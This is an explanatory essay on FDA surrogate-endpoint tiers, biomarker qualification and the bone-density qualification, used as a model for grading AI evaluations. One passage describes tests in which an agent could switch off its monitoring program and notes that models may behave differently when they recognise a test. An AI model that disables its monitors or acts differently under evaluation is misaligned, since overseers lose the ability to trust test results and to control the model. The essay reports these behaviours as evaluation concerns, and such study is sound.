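# FDA surrogate endpoint tiers and biomarker qualification as a model for grading AI evaluations

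## How the FDA grades substitute measures, and what an AI evaluation is

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, often before anyone can know how patients will fare over the following years. A drug for high blood pressure, for example, is supposed to prevent strokes. But few patients have a stroke in any one year, so a trial that counts strokes needs many patients and a long time. Trials can instead measure blood pressure, which changes within weeks, and treat a fall as evidence that fewer strokes will follow. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, face a similar problem. They must decide whether a new model should be released, and with what safeguards, before anyone has seen what people will do with it, so they rely on tests.

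### Outcomes and their substitutes

The FDA accepts blood pressure as a substitute measure because of a long record of evidence. According to the agency's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, many trials of different pressure-lowering drugs showed that reducing systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) reduced the risk of stroke. If only one family of drugs had shown the link, the benefit might have come from something else those drugs do. The FDA routinely relies on substitute measures, and between 2010 and 2012 it approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of one.

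The vocabulary comes from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016). A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives; stroke, pain and death are examples. A biomarker is a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal biological process, a disease process, or a response to a treatment or exposure. Blood sugar, tumor size and blood pressure are biomarkers rather than clinical outcomes. A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in a trial in place of a clinical outcome because researchers expect it to predict that outcome. In regulatory practice, it is nearly always a biomarker.

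Surrogates can stand in for harms as well as benefits. For example, drug developers monitor the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram, because a drug that lengthens it may cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

For a marker to serve as a surrogate endpoint, a treatment's effect on the marker must predict its effect on the outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, in *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), uses the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials to show that a correlation across patients is necessary but not sufficient. After a heart attack, patients who have more than ten premature ventricular beats an hour (early contractions of the heart's lower chambers) have a higher risk of sudden death, so a drug that suppressed those beats seemed likely to save lives. In the trials, three drugs substantially reduced the rate of premature beats but markedly increased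 mortality. The beats identified patients at risk, but they didn't show whether suppressing them with a drug would lower that risk, because a drug can work through several mechanisms, some of which may not affect the marker.

### The three tiers and what each permits

The FDA sorts surrogates by how well the evidence supports that claim.

A candidate surrogate is a measure that researchers are still studying to see whether it predicts the clinical outcome. Companies can measure it in their trials but cannot use it to support approval, according to three FDA staff members (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022, *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*).

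A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale, based on the mechanism of the disease or patterns across populations, but too little clinical data to be validated. Tumor shrinkage is one in certain cancers. Such a surrogate can support accelerated approval, which the FDA created by regulation in 1992 and Congress wrote into law in 1997. This route is open only for serious or life-threatening conditions. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* also requires the agency to consider how severe and how rare the condition is and whether patients have alternatives, as well as the evidence.

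A company that receives accelerated approval normally has to run a confirmatory trial, a further study to show that the predicted benefit occurs. Under the statute, the FDA "may" require this trial and must publish its reasons if it does not. The regulation, as quoted in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, is stricter and makes approval subject to further study wherever the relation between the surrogate and the clinical benefit is uncertain. By the day of approval, the FDA must specify the conditions of the trial, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date. It can also require the trial to be underway before it approves the drug. The FDA may use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the company delays the trial, if the trial fails to verify the benefit, if other evidence fails to show that the drug is safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug with false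 claims.

The FDA's draft guidance on accelerated approval, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), acknowledges that patients may bear the risks of a drug that turns out to have no benefit, and that smaller or shorter trials reveal less about rare or delayed side effects. Under the same draft, the FDA should not consider accelerated approval at all where an adequate trial to verify the benefit would be infeasible. This condition has large consequences for anyone borrowing the scheme, because it limits the middle tier to cases where someone can later collect the missing evidence.

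A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit. It can support traditional approval without further study to demonstrate that benefit directly. For example, a fall in hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is a validated surrogate for fewer complications in the small blood vessels of people with diabetes, not for better health in general. Validation usually takes several randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and observational studies alone are generally not enough. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group allows exceptions where the marker lies directly on the path of the disease, or is the disease. In hepatitis C, the absence of detectable virus twelve weeks after treatment was validated largely from observational cohorts, because clinicians regard it as a cure of the infection.

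Traditional approval on a surrogate is common, at least in cancer. A *JAMA* study found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades relied on surrogate endpoints and were traditional, not accelerated, approvals for expanded uses, RAPS reported in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### Tier, listing and qualification

A tier describes the strength of the evidence for a surrogate. FDA documents also refer to listings and qualifications, which are easy to mistake for tiers.

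A listing is an entry in the FDA's public table of surrogate endpoints. It records that a company has used the surrogate to win approval, or that the FDA anticipates the surrogate could be appropriate for this use. Agyeman and colleagues describe the table as a reference point that developers should follow up with further research or a conversation with the agency.

Qualification is a formal decision that a tool can be relied on for a particular interpretation and application within a stated context of use. The context of use is the exact statement of what the measure may be used for, in whom and for which decision. Noone explains in *The Biomarker Qualification Process*, a training module for applicants, that many drug programs can use a qualified biomarker without the FDA's drug center reconfirming its suitability each time.

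Total kidney volume shows how narrow such a permission can be. In polycystic kidney disease, cysts enlarge the kidneys over many years, and in 2016 the FDA qualified kidney volume as a way to pick patients at high risk of decline for clinical trials. Any developer can use it for that purpose, but one who wanted to present slower kidney growth as proof that a drug works would need to make a separate case with more evidence. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) states the general rule that a measure fit for one regulatory purpose is not necessarily fit for another.

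Qualification is voluntary. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* explains that a company can use an unqualified tool, which the agency's reviewers will then judge as part of that company's application. Qualifying a tool lets developers pool their data and make the case for it once. A requestor can also start with a limited context of use and submit new data later to widen it.

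### Two kinds of validation

There are two kinds of evidence for a measure. Analytical validation is evidence that a tool measures what it is meant to measure, accurately and repeatably. For blood pressure, this means showing that the cuff gives the true pressure and gives the same result when a different nurse takes the reading. Clinical validation is evidence that the measurement relates to the outcome of interest in the stated use, for example that blood pressure predicts strokes.

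A tool can pass the first test and fail the second. In the heart-rhythm trials, every count of premature beats could have been right, and the inference from fewer beats to fewer deaths would still have been wrong. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group describes analytical validation as validation of technical performance, not of usefulness. Failing the first test also undermines the second, because a noisy instrument hides any relation between the measurement and the outcome.

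How much evidence a marker needs depends on the consequences if it is wrong. If a trial uses a poor marker to select patients, it may lack the statistical power to detect a drug's effect, and the sponsor loses time and money. If the FDA approves a drug based on a poor marker, patients may take a drug that does not help them. The working group therefore starts any validation effort by defining the measurement's purpose, the setting in which it will be used, and the benefits and risks of using it there. It then decides what kind of evidence is needed and how much.

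### What section 507 requires

The FDA ran a voluntary qualification program for years before Congress wrote it into law. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 507 to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Qualification of drug development tools*, covers biomarkers, assessments of clinical outcomes, and any other method, material or measure that the agency finds helpful to drug development. Applicants make three successive submissions, and the FDA decides whether to qualify the tool based on the scientific merit of the last. The agency may consult outside experts during the process.

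Once the FDA has qualified a tool, "any person" may use it in its context of use to support a drug's approval or its investigational use in trials. The FDA can rescind or modify the qualification if the tool proves inappropriate for that context, for instance because new information undermines the original basis. The party that requested the qualification can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect.

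Section 507 also requires the FDA to update a public record of each submission at least twice a year, including its stage, the data and evidence in it, and the agency's written determinations and summary reviews. The law protects trade secrets contained in drug applications. Since 2019 it has also let the FDA withhold information about tools for developing countermeasures, such as treatments for a biological attack, where disclosure could significantly affect national security, but the agency must publicly acknowledge that it has withheld something. AI testing involves the same tension between disclosure and security, because a published test for dangerous biological knowledge can itself contain some of that knowledge.

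Section 507 leaves the standard of evidence for approving a drug unchanged. Qualifying a tool settles whether the measure is acceptable, but the sponsor must still show the drug's effect.

### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Most evaluations that matter for regulation test large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer.

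Capability tests measure the best a model can do. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, scored by the share the model gets right. For tasks without a short answer, testers give the model a computer environment and a job, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and check whether it succeeds. In an uplift trial, researchers assign some participants an AI system and others ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do the task.

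Tests of conduct measure what a model tends to do, which can differ greatly from what it can do. A model able to write malicious software may refuse to write it. Testers send harmful requests, plainly or in disguise, and count the refusals. They also stage situations in which misbehavior would give the model an advantage, for example by giving an agent a task that it could finish faster by switching off the program that monitors it. Unlike a blood sample, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whether or not its output shows this. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

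Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A typical policy sets a threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If testing indicates that a model could do this, the developer adds stronger filters and security before release, or holds the model back. A score below the threshold supports lighter safeguards, so the more serious error is a score that is wrongly low.

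In the FDA's terms, an AI evaluation's score is the substitute measure, and the clinical outcome corresponds to what happens when people use the model, such as a cyberattack that succeeds or a programmer who finishes more work. Analytical validation of a benchmark would mean showing, among other things, that its answer key is right, that repeated runs agree, and that the model had not seen the questions in training. Clinical validation would mean showing that scores relate to events outside the test. For a score to be a surrogate in the full sense, changes to a model that improve the score would also have to improve the real-world outcome. The heart-rhythm drugs failed the equivalent requirement. Training a model until it passes a safety test could improve its score without making it less dangerous.

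A public body could fairly easily copy the FDA's procedure by grading AI evaluations as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, and qualifying some of them for specific regulatory uses that any developer could rely on. The evidence would be harder to get, because the FDA's upper tiers depend on a record of cases in which researchers knew both the effect on the marker and the effect on patients, or on a realistic prospect of building one. The equivalent for AI would be a record comparing test scores with what happened when people used the systems, across enough models and safeguards to show whether the scores predict the outcomes. How much of the FDA's model can carry over depends on where such a record exists, and on whether anyone could build one for the harms that regulators most want to prevent.

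## The FDA's public table of surrogate endpoints

In 2016 Congress told the FDA to publish every surrogate endpoint on which it had based a drug approval. The agency released the first version of the list in July 2018 and has to update it every six months. In late November 2026 the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* had separate parts for adult cancers, other adult diseases, childhood cancers, and other childhood diseases. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope*, the table contains more than 200 surrogates. It would be the easiest part of the FDA's work with surrogates to imitate for AI evaluations, since it is only a list.

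### How to read a row

The table has five columns, with a sixth for age range in the children's parts. The rows below, slightly shortened, come from the adult part for diseases other than cancer.

| Disease or use | Patient population | Surrogate endpoint | Type of approval | Drug mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Patients with hypertension | Blood pressure | Traditional | Mechanism agnostic |
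| HIV-1 | Patients with HIV-1 | Undetectable virus in plasma | Traditional | Antiviral |
| HIV-1 | Highly treatment-experienced patients | More than 0.5 log reduction in plasma virus | Traditional | Antiviral |
| Polycystic kidney disease | Patients with the dominant inherited form | Total kidney volume (not yet used for an approval) | Accelerated | Mechanism agnostic |
| Alzheimer's disease | Patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia | Reduction in amyloid beta plaques | Accelerated | Monoclonal antibody |
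| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Patients whose mutation is amenable to exon skipping | Skeletal muscle dystrophin | Accelerated | Antisense oligonucleotide |
| Preterm birth | Women carrying one baby who have had a spontaneous preterm birth | Delivery before 37 weeks | Accelerated | Progesterone analog |

"Mechanism agnostic" in the blood pressure row means many kinds of drug can act on the disease pathway where the surrogate lies. A company with a new kind of pressure-lowering drug can start from that row. The Alzheimer's row covers only monoclonal antibodies, manufactured proteins that bind to one target, so a company with a pill that cleared amyloid could not assume the row applied to the pill.

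The two HIV rows use the same blood test with different thresholds. For most patients, the virus has to fall to a level too low to detect. For people who have already tried many HIV drugs, a fall to about a third of the starting level is enough.

Total kidney volume has an asterisk because no drug has yet been approved on the basis of it. Its listing in the table is separate from its 2016 qualification, which covers only selecting patients for trials.

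Rows for cancer are much broader. A single row covers tumor shrinkage in dozens of solid tumors, from breast cancer to Kaposi's sarcoma, and lists the type of approval as "Accelerated/Traditional". According to a footnote, the type depends on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, the remaining uncertainty and the other treatments available. A company can learn from the row that the FDA has accepted tumor shrinkage for at least one of these cancers, but little about what the agency would accept next time.

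The table uses "accelerated" for reasonably likely surrogates and "traditional" for validated ones, and it omits candidate surrogates. No row cites the evidence for its surrogate or names the clinical outcome that the surrogate should predict. The FDA warns that it decides case by case whether a surrogate is acceptable, and that companies should not assume a surrogate accepted in one setting will be accepted in another.

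Agyeman and colleagues built the table to correct a belief that the FDA accepts only a few surrogates, and to give companies and reviewers a common starting point when they meet to discuss a new one. The work also let divisions within the agency compare their practices. The team compiled the rows from drug labels, guidance documents, minutes of meetings with companies going back to 1997, and the memories of staff. They left out drug names partly because some rows refer to drugs still in development, and left out measurement methods because these change too quickly. They wrote that the reasons for accepting each surrogate were beyond the scope of their article.

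The FDA also has rules for changing a row. When a reasonably likely surrogate becomes a validated one, the FDA changes its row from "accelerated" to "traditional". If confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA says it no longer accepts the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table. It also leaves out surrogates that newer science has made unacceptable. The last three rows above show how well these rules match practice.

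### Preterm birth: the drug went, the row stayed

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly injection of a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone, for women carrying one baby who had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth. The surrogate endpoint was birth before 37 weeks. Babies born that early are more likely to die or to have lasting disabilities because they have had less time to develop, so a drug that kept more pregnancies going past 37 weeks was expected to produce healthier babies.

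In the trial behind the approval, the drug cut the risk of preterm birth by about a third, and monitors stopped the trial early because they thought it unethical to keep recruiting. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one to find out.

*17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)* (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) reports the result of a trial that randomly assigned 1,708 women in nine countries to the drug or a placebo, two to one. Among women on the drug, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. Among newborns, 5.6 percent in the drug group and 5.0 percent in the placebo group died or had at least one of five serious complications, such as severe bleeding in the brain. Neither difference was statistically significant.

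Covis, which owned Makena by then, argued that the second trial had enrolled the wrong women. American doctors had already adopted the drug as standard care, and more than three quarters of the participants came from other countries. The planners had expected 30 percent of the placebo group to deliver before 35 weeks, but the participants turned out to be at lower risk. The objection is reasonable, because a trial with few preterm births is less likely to detect a reduction in them. The FDA's drug center answered it in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). It had looked for groups of women who benefited, including those at higher risk, and found none in either trial. A later meta-analysis of randomized trials, *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, also found no reduction in preterm births or in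 harm to newborns.

The last study visit was in October 2018, but the drug center did not propose withdrawal until October 2020, and the hearing did not take place until October 2022. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, records that the advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit to newborns. It then voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena was effective even at preventing preterm birth. In April 2023, twelve years after approving Makena, the FDA withdrew the drug and its generic versions. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market; in earlier cases, companies had given up once the FDA made its intention clear.

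Under the rule about failed confirmatory trials, the FDA should have removed the row for preterm birth. The row was still in the table in late November 2026, more than three and a half years later, and its mechanism column listed "progesterone analog", the class that includes Makena. The table contains no explanation for keeping the row.

A company reading the row would not learn that Makena, the only drug approved on that basis, had failed. The FDA's rule makes no exception for this situation, though one could argue for keeping the row because Makena did not delay births in the second trial, so the trial could not show whether a drug that did delay them would help newborns. The row is also odd because the drug center's briefing classes delivery before 37 weeks as an "intermediate clinical endpoint", a treatment effect that doctors can measure earlier than death or irreversible harm, rather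 than as a surrogate.

### Amyloid: one drug abandoned, another confirmed

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques of a protein called amyloid beta in their brains, and many researchers believe that its buildup helps cause the disease. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an antibody that clears the plaques. Dawoud, Naci and colleagues objected that several earlier studies had shown that shrinking plaques does not predictably delay cognitive decline. An FDA advisory committee had recommended against approval. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agency's statistical reviewers had also found no association between changes in amyloid and the clinical results in aducanumab's main trials.

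Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited coverage of this class of drugs to patients in approved studies. In January 2024, Biogen, the manufacturer, announced that it would give up aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which left the drug's clinical benefit unconfirmed.

A second antibody, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease confirmed that it slowed decline. The researchers scored memory and daily functioning on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse. After 18 months, the average score had worsened by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo. The FDA converted the drug to traditional approval in July 2023. Doctors still disagree about whether a patient would notice a difference of less than half a point.

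The amyloid row was still marked "accelerated" in November 2026. If the label is read as a tier, this seems right to me on the evidence, because a trial of one antibody can show that the antibody works without showing that a given reduction in amyloid predicts a given benefit.

### Dystrophin: four drugs on one marker

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibers, and they gradually lose the ability to walk. Exon-skipping drugs make cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and produce a shorter version of the protein. The case for using dystrophin as a surrogate endpoint came partly from Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease in which patients make some partly working dystrophin and keep their strength for longer.

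The FDA approved the first of these drugs, eteplirsen, in 2016 against the advice of its advisory committee and its scientific staff. According to the drug's label, the average dystrophin level in one study rose only from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal over 48 weeks. The FDA later approved three more drugs based on the same surrogate, and the Federation of American Scientists found that no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit for any of the four.

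The confirmatory results so far are poor. In 2024 Nippon Shinyaku reported that its drug viltolarsen had not significantly improved how quickly boys could stand up from the floor. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that boys on golodirsen or casimersen did not climb four steps significantly faster than boys on a placebo in a 96-week trial. Sarepta still planned to ask the FDA to convert both drugs to traditional approval. A year later the dystrophin row was still in the table, marked "accelerated".

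In 2023 the FDA also gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a related gene therapy that makes the body produce a miniature form of dystrophin, based on the level of that protein alone. *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) reports that treated boys then gained 2.6 points on a movement scale over a year, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, but the difference was not significant. Two secondary measures did favor the drug. In June 2024 the FDA granted traditional approval for patients who can walk.

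### What a failed trial can show

McIntyre asks whether a failed confirmatory trial shows that the drug failed or that the surrogate did. The answer depends on whether the drug changed the surrogate. Makena did not, so its failure is evidence against the drug and does not test the surrogate. The exon-skipping drugs do raise dystrophin, so their failures are at least some evidence against dystrophin as a surrogate. But the increases may have been too small to matter, or the trials too short, and a larger increase might still help.

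This ambiguity makes it hard to apply a rule that drops a surrogate after a failed trial. The rule also has greater consequences as more products share a surrogate, because one bad result then casts doubt on all of them. AI evaluations would have the same difficulty. If developers added a safeguard that improved a test score but misuse did not fall, regulators would need to know whether the safeguard had worked outside the test before concluding that the test was flawed.

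### The duty to confirm, and the 2022 reform

The middle tier depends on companies finishing their confirmatory trials and on the FDA acting on the results. Makena exposed weaknesses in both. Its trial took nine years, and the FDA's drug center argued that leaving Makena on the market would make another placebo-controlled trial infeasible. Accelerated approval can therefore make it harder to collect the evidence it requires.

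In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. Companies now have to report on the trial's progress about twice a year. The act also replaced the withdrawal hearing with a faster procedure, in which a company can meet the commissioner and appeal in writing. As Witten notes, the new procedure did not apply to cases already in progress, so Makena went through the old one.

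Even a completed trial may not measure a clinical outcome. RAPS reported on a 2025 *JAMA* study of 50 products for diseases other than cancer that had received accelerated approval. Of these, 28 still had accelerated status and 3 had left the market. The FDA had converted the other 19 to regular approval, 10 of them based on surrogates. For cancer, McIntyre describes a 2024 study in which only 40 percent of conversions were based on longer survival, while 44 percent were based on progression-free survival. That is the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies, and it is also a surrogate. A product can thus move from the middle tier to full approval without anyone learning whether the original surrogate predicted how patients would fare.

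### The evidence behind the rows

The most direct evidence for a validated surrogate is trial-level surrogacy, the degree to which treatments' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on the outcome across many trials. Researchers estimate it by collecting trials that measured both, plotting one effect against the other, and calculating how closely the points follow a line.

In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach and colleagues (2024) searched for meta-analyses of clinical trials on 37 surrogates from the adult table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They found none for 22 of the surrogates. For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses, which examined 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. The meta-analyses reported a correlation for 59 of the pairings, and only 10 of those met the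 researchers' standard for high strength, a correlation of at least 0.85. At a correlation of 0.85, effects on the surrogate account for about 72 percent of the variation in effects on the outcome.

Most of the gaps are in the rows for traditional approval, even though the evidence in the "accelerated" rows is incomplete by definition. Craven (2024) gives a figure of 17 surrogates, or 77 percent, for traditional approval, and 17 is 77 percent only of the 22 surrogates without a meta-analysis. Missing evidence is least likely to turn up later for these rows, because traditional approval carries no duty to confirm the predicted benefit.

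These numbers don't show that most of the surrogates are bad. The lack of a published meta-analysis is not evidence of a weak relation, and some markers hardly need one. FDA officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists have said that they also consider mechanistic evidence, epidemiology and the agency's own analyses of trial data. Wallach and colleagues accepted meta-analyses of any clinical outcome, so some of the weak pairings may involve outcomes that the FDA never expected the surrogate to predict. Readers can't check this from the table because it doesn't name the outcomes.

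The evidence on cancer surrogates is not reassuring either. In *Evaluating the evidence behind the surrogate measures included in the FDA’s table*, Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2020) found that many of the listed cancer surrogates were untested or only weakly related to survival. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA had conducted on cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival.

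The table lists progression-free survival in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as suitable for traditional approval, although its relation to overall survival is weak. McIntyre reports a correlation of 0.65 between the two across trials from 2005 to 2019, well below Wallach's standard. In one trial, BELLINI, the drug clearly delayed progression, but patients on placebo survived longer overall. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the surrogate did not reflect harm that the drug caused.

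### The complaint about the table

Critics mostly want the FDA to keep the table and add to it. Vinay Prasad, then at Oregon Health and Science University, was the harshest. Brennan (2018) reported in *Surrogate Endpoints Table* that he called the cancer rows "pretty much useless" because they omitted the strength of the correlation and the drugs that had relied on each surrogate. Wallach was milder. He told Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers*, that the table was "an important and necessary step" but needed a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or a note that no studies exist.

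Agyeman and colleagues never offered the table as a ranking of evidence, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, drug developers treat a listing as acceptance whatever the evidence behind it. Developers will probably read any regulator's public list this way, however many warnings accompany it, and would do the same with a list of AI evaluations.

The federation recommends that each row name the outcome its surrogate predicts and cite the evidence, and that outside experts review the rows every year and retire those that fail. It also notes that a company with a drug already on the market has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit the surrogate used to approve the drug. Better labeling would not change that, so the federation wants public agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, to fund the validation studies.

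## Bone density: the first surrogate endpoint qualified through the program

On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a validated surrogate endpoint for trials of osteoporosis drugs. It was the first surrogate endpoint to be qualified through the program, and the researchers who sought its qualification had worked on it for twelve years. They used data from many trials to estimate how well a drug's effect on bone density predicts its effect on patients. Many rows of the FDA's public table lack such an estimate.

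Osteoporosis weakens bones, most often in women after menopause, until a minor fall can break them. Doctors diagnose it with dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose X-ray scan that measures bone mineral density, the amount of mineral in a given area of bone. The outcome that matters is a fracture, especially of the hip. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a history of the qualification project from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

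Trials that count fractures, like those that count strokes, have to be very large. IFP estimates that a typical final-stage trial enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 participants, takes three to five years and costs more than $500 million. It estimates that a trial measuring bone density would need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million.

### How density lost its standing

Drug developers already used bone density as a surrogate before the 1990s, when a trial of sodium fluoride discredited it. Over two years, fluoride raised density at the neck of the thigh bone by 4.5 percentage points more than placebo did. Fractures outside the spine roughly tripled, though a gain of that size should have reduced them. Later studies found that this happened because fluoride changes the chemistry of the bone mineral, which makes bone denser but more brittle.

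A 1991 trial of another drug, etidronate, added to the suspicion because fractures seemed to rise in one group of patients in the third year. The investigators thought the rise was probably due to chance, and the drug reduced fractures overall. IFP argues that regulators would have dismissed the result as noise if they had not already seen the fluoride results.

From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that an osteoporosis drug reduced fractures to win approval. In September 2002 an FDA advisory committee recommended keeping that requirement, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (*FDA seeks osteoporosis trial design comments*, 2004).

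### Collecting the trials

In 2013 a group of academics started the project that became the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density (BMD) as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE). The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that runs research partnerships between companies and public agencies, supported the project, and the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) later did too. The group didn't need to run new trials because nearly every osteoporosis trial had measured bone density as well as counting fractures, so the evidence was already in company files.

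Collecting the data took years. The researchers had to trace some datasets that had changed owners through mergers, and each company had its own legal conditions for sharing patient records. Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, said in ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) that about 15 companies had run the major trials the team wanted. According to FNIH, the final collection covered 52 trials and more than 160,000 participants.

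The effort had about $2 million in total funding, most of it from drug companies, and its leaders fitted it around their teaching and clinical work. At one point they took a grant from the National Dairy Council. IFP blames the incentives, arguing that no single company has much reason to pay because a qualified surrogate helps every company in the field, including those that paid nothing.

AI developers would have the same reason to hold back from a shared validation project. The project would also lack SABRE's major advantage, that the trials had already recorded the outcome.

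### Why a correlation across patients is not enough

Women with low bone density break more bones. One study followed 9,704 American women, and the quarter with the lowest hip density had about ten times as many hip fractures as the quarter with the highest. Density is therefore a good way to find women at risk, but a marker of risk may still be a poor surrogate, as premature beats were in the heart-rhythm trials.

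The statistician Ross Prentice set out stricter conditions in 1989. The treatment must change both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must be associated with the outcome. The surrogate must also account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is the hardest condition to meet. It means that if a woman on the drug and a woman on placebo end up with the same bone density, they should have the same risk of fracture. Bone density fails this condition badly for fluoride, because bone of a given density was weaker in patients who took it.

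A single trial can hardly prove the last condition. Showing that no effect remains after accounting for density would take a very large number of fractures, and women who reach the same density on different treatments may differ in other ways. Researchers therefore often estimate what proportion of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. SABRE's main paper, *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (2020), set out to estimate this proportion for density and to compare results across trials.

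The comparison across trials matters more to a regulator. The FDA needs to know what bone density predicts about the next drug, and even a perfect result in one trial would apply only to the drug tested.

### One point for each trial

To measure trial-level surrogacy, the SABRE team summarized each trial with two numbers. The first was the drug's effect on bone density. If hip density rose by 3 percent on the drug and fell by 1 percent on placebo, the effect was 4 percentage points. The second was the drug's effect on fractures, expressed as a relative risk. A relative risk of 0.6 means 40 percent fewer fractures on the drug than on placebo, and 1 means no difference.

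Each trial then became a point on a graph, with the density effect along the bottom and the fracture effect up the side. The team fitted a straight line through the points, giving more weight to trials with more precise fracture results:

log(relative risk) = a + b × (density effect)

On a logarithmic scale, halving the risk and doubling it are equally far from no effect. A negative b means that drugs with larger gains in density prevent more fractures. This procedure, called meta-regression, also gives R-squared, the share of the variation in fracture effects between trials that density effects account for. An R-squared of 1 means that every trial falls exactly on the line, and 0 means that density effects don't help predict fracture effects.

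The R-squared values below come from Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*. The thresholds, explained later, come from Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2020), *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density*. The exception is the threshold for clinical fractures, which comes from Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*. All these figures use total hip density after 24 months.

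| Type of fracture | R-squared | 95% confidence interval | Smallest density effect that predicts fewer fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.84 | 1.42 points |
| Hip | 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.65 | 3.18 points |
| Any bone outside the spine | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.72 | 2.13 points |
| All clinical fractures | 0.71 | 0.32 to 0.83 | 2.04 points |
| All fractures, including spine fractures seen only on X-ray | 0.66 | 0.25 to 0.80 | 1.83 points |

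The spine result just meets the standard that Wallach and colleagues used for high strength, equivalent to an R-squared of about 0.72. The hip result is far below it, although hip fractures do the most harm. Part of the reason is that hip fractures are rare. The analysis included 837, compared with 4,402 spine fractures, so each trial's hip estimate is noisy and the points would scatter even if the underlying relation were strong. Noise is a plausible explanation, but distinguishing it from a weak relation would require more fractures, and the confidence interval for the hip extends almost to zero.

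IFP cites an R-squared of 0.65 as a common benchmark for strong surrogacy and reports that at least one measure of bone density passed it for fractures outside the spine. Total hip density, the measure the FDA qualified, reached only 0.53 for those fractures. For comparison, IFP gives 0.58 for diastolic blood pressure (the lower number in a reading) as a predictor of stroke, and regulators have relied on blood pressure for decades.

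The wide intervals also reflect the small number of trials, since each trial counts as one data point. Only 14 or 15 of the 52 trials that SABRE collected, depending on the type of fracture, could be used in the 24-month analysis, even though those trials enrolled 70,000 to 81,000 people. A similar study of AI evaluations would need results from many models or safeguards, no matter how many questions each evaluation contained.

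### Reading off the threshold

A regulator reviewing a new drug knows its effect on density and wants to predict whether it will prevent fractures. The line gives a best guess, but a new trial's result won't fall exactly on it. Statisticians therefore draw a band around the line, wide enough that the result should fall inside it 95 percent of the time. The surrogate threshold effect is the density effect at which the upper edge of this band crosses a relative risk of 1. If a drug's effect on density is larger than that, even the worst result within the band would mean fewer fractures.

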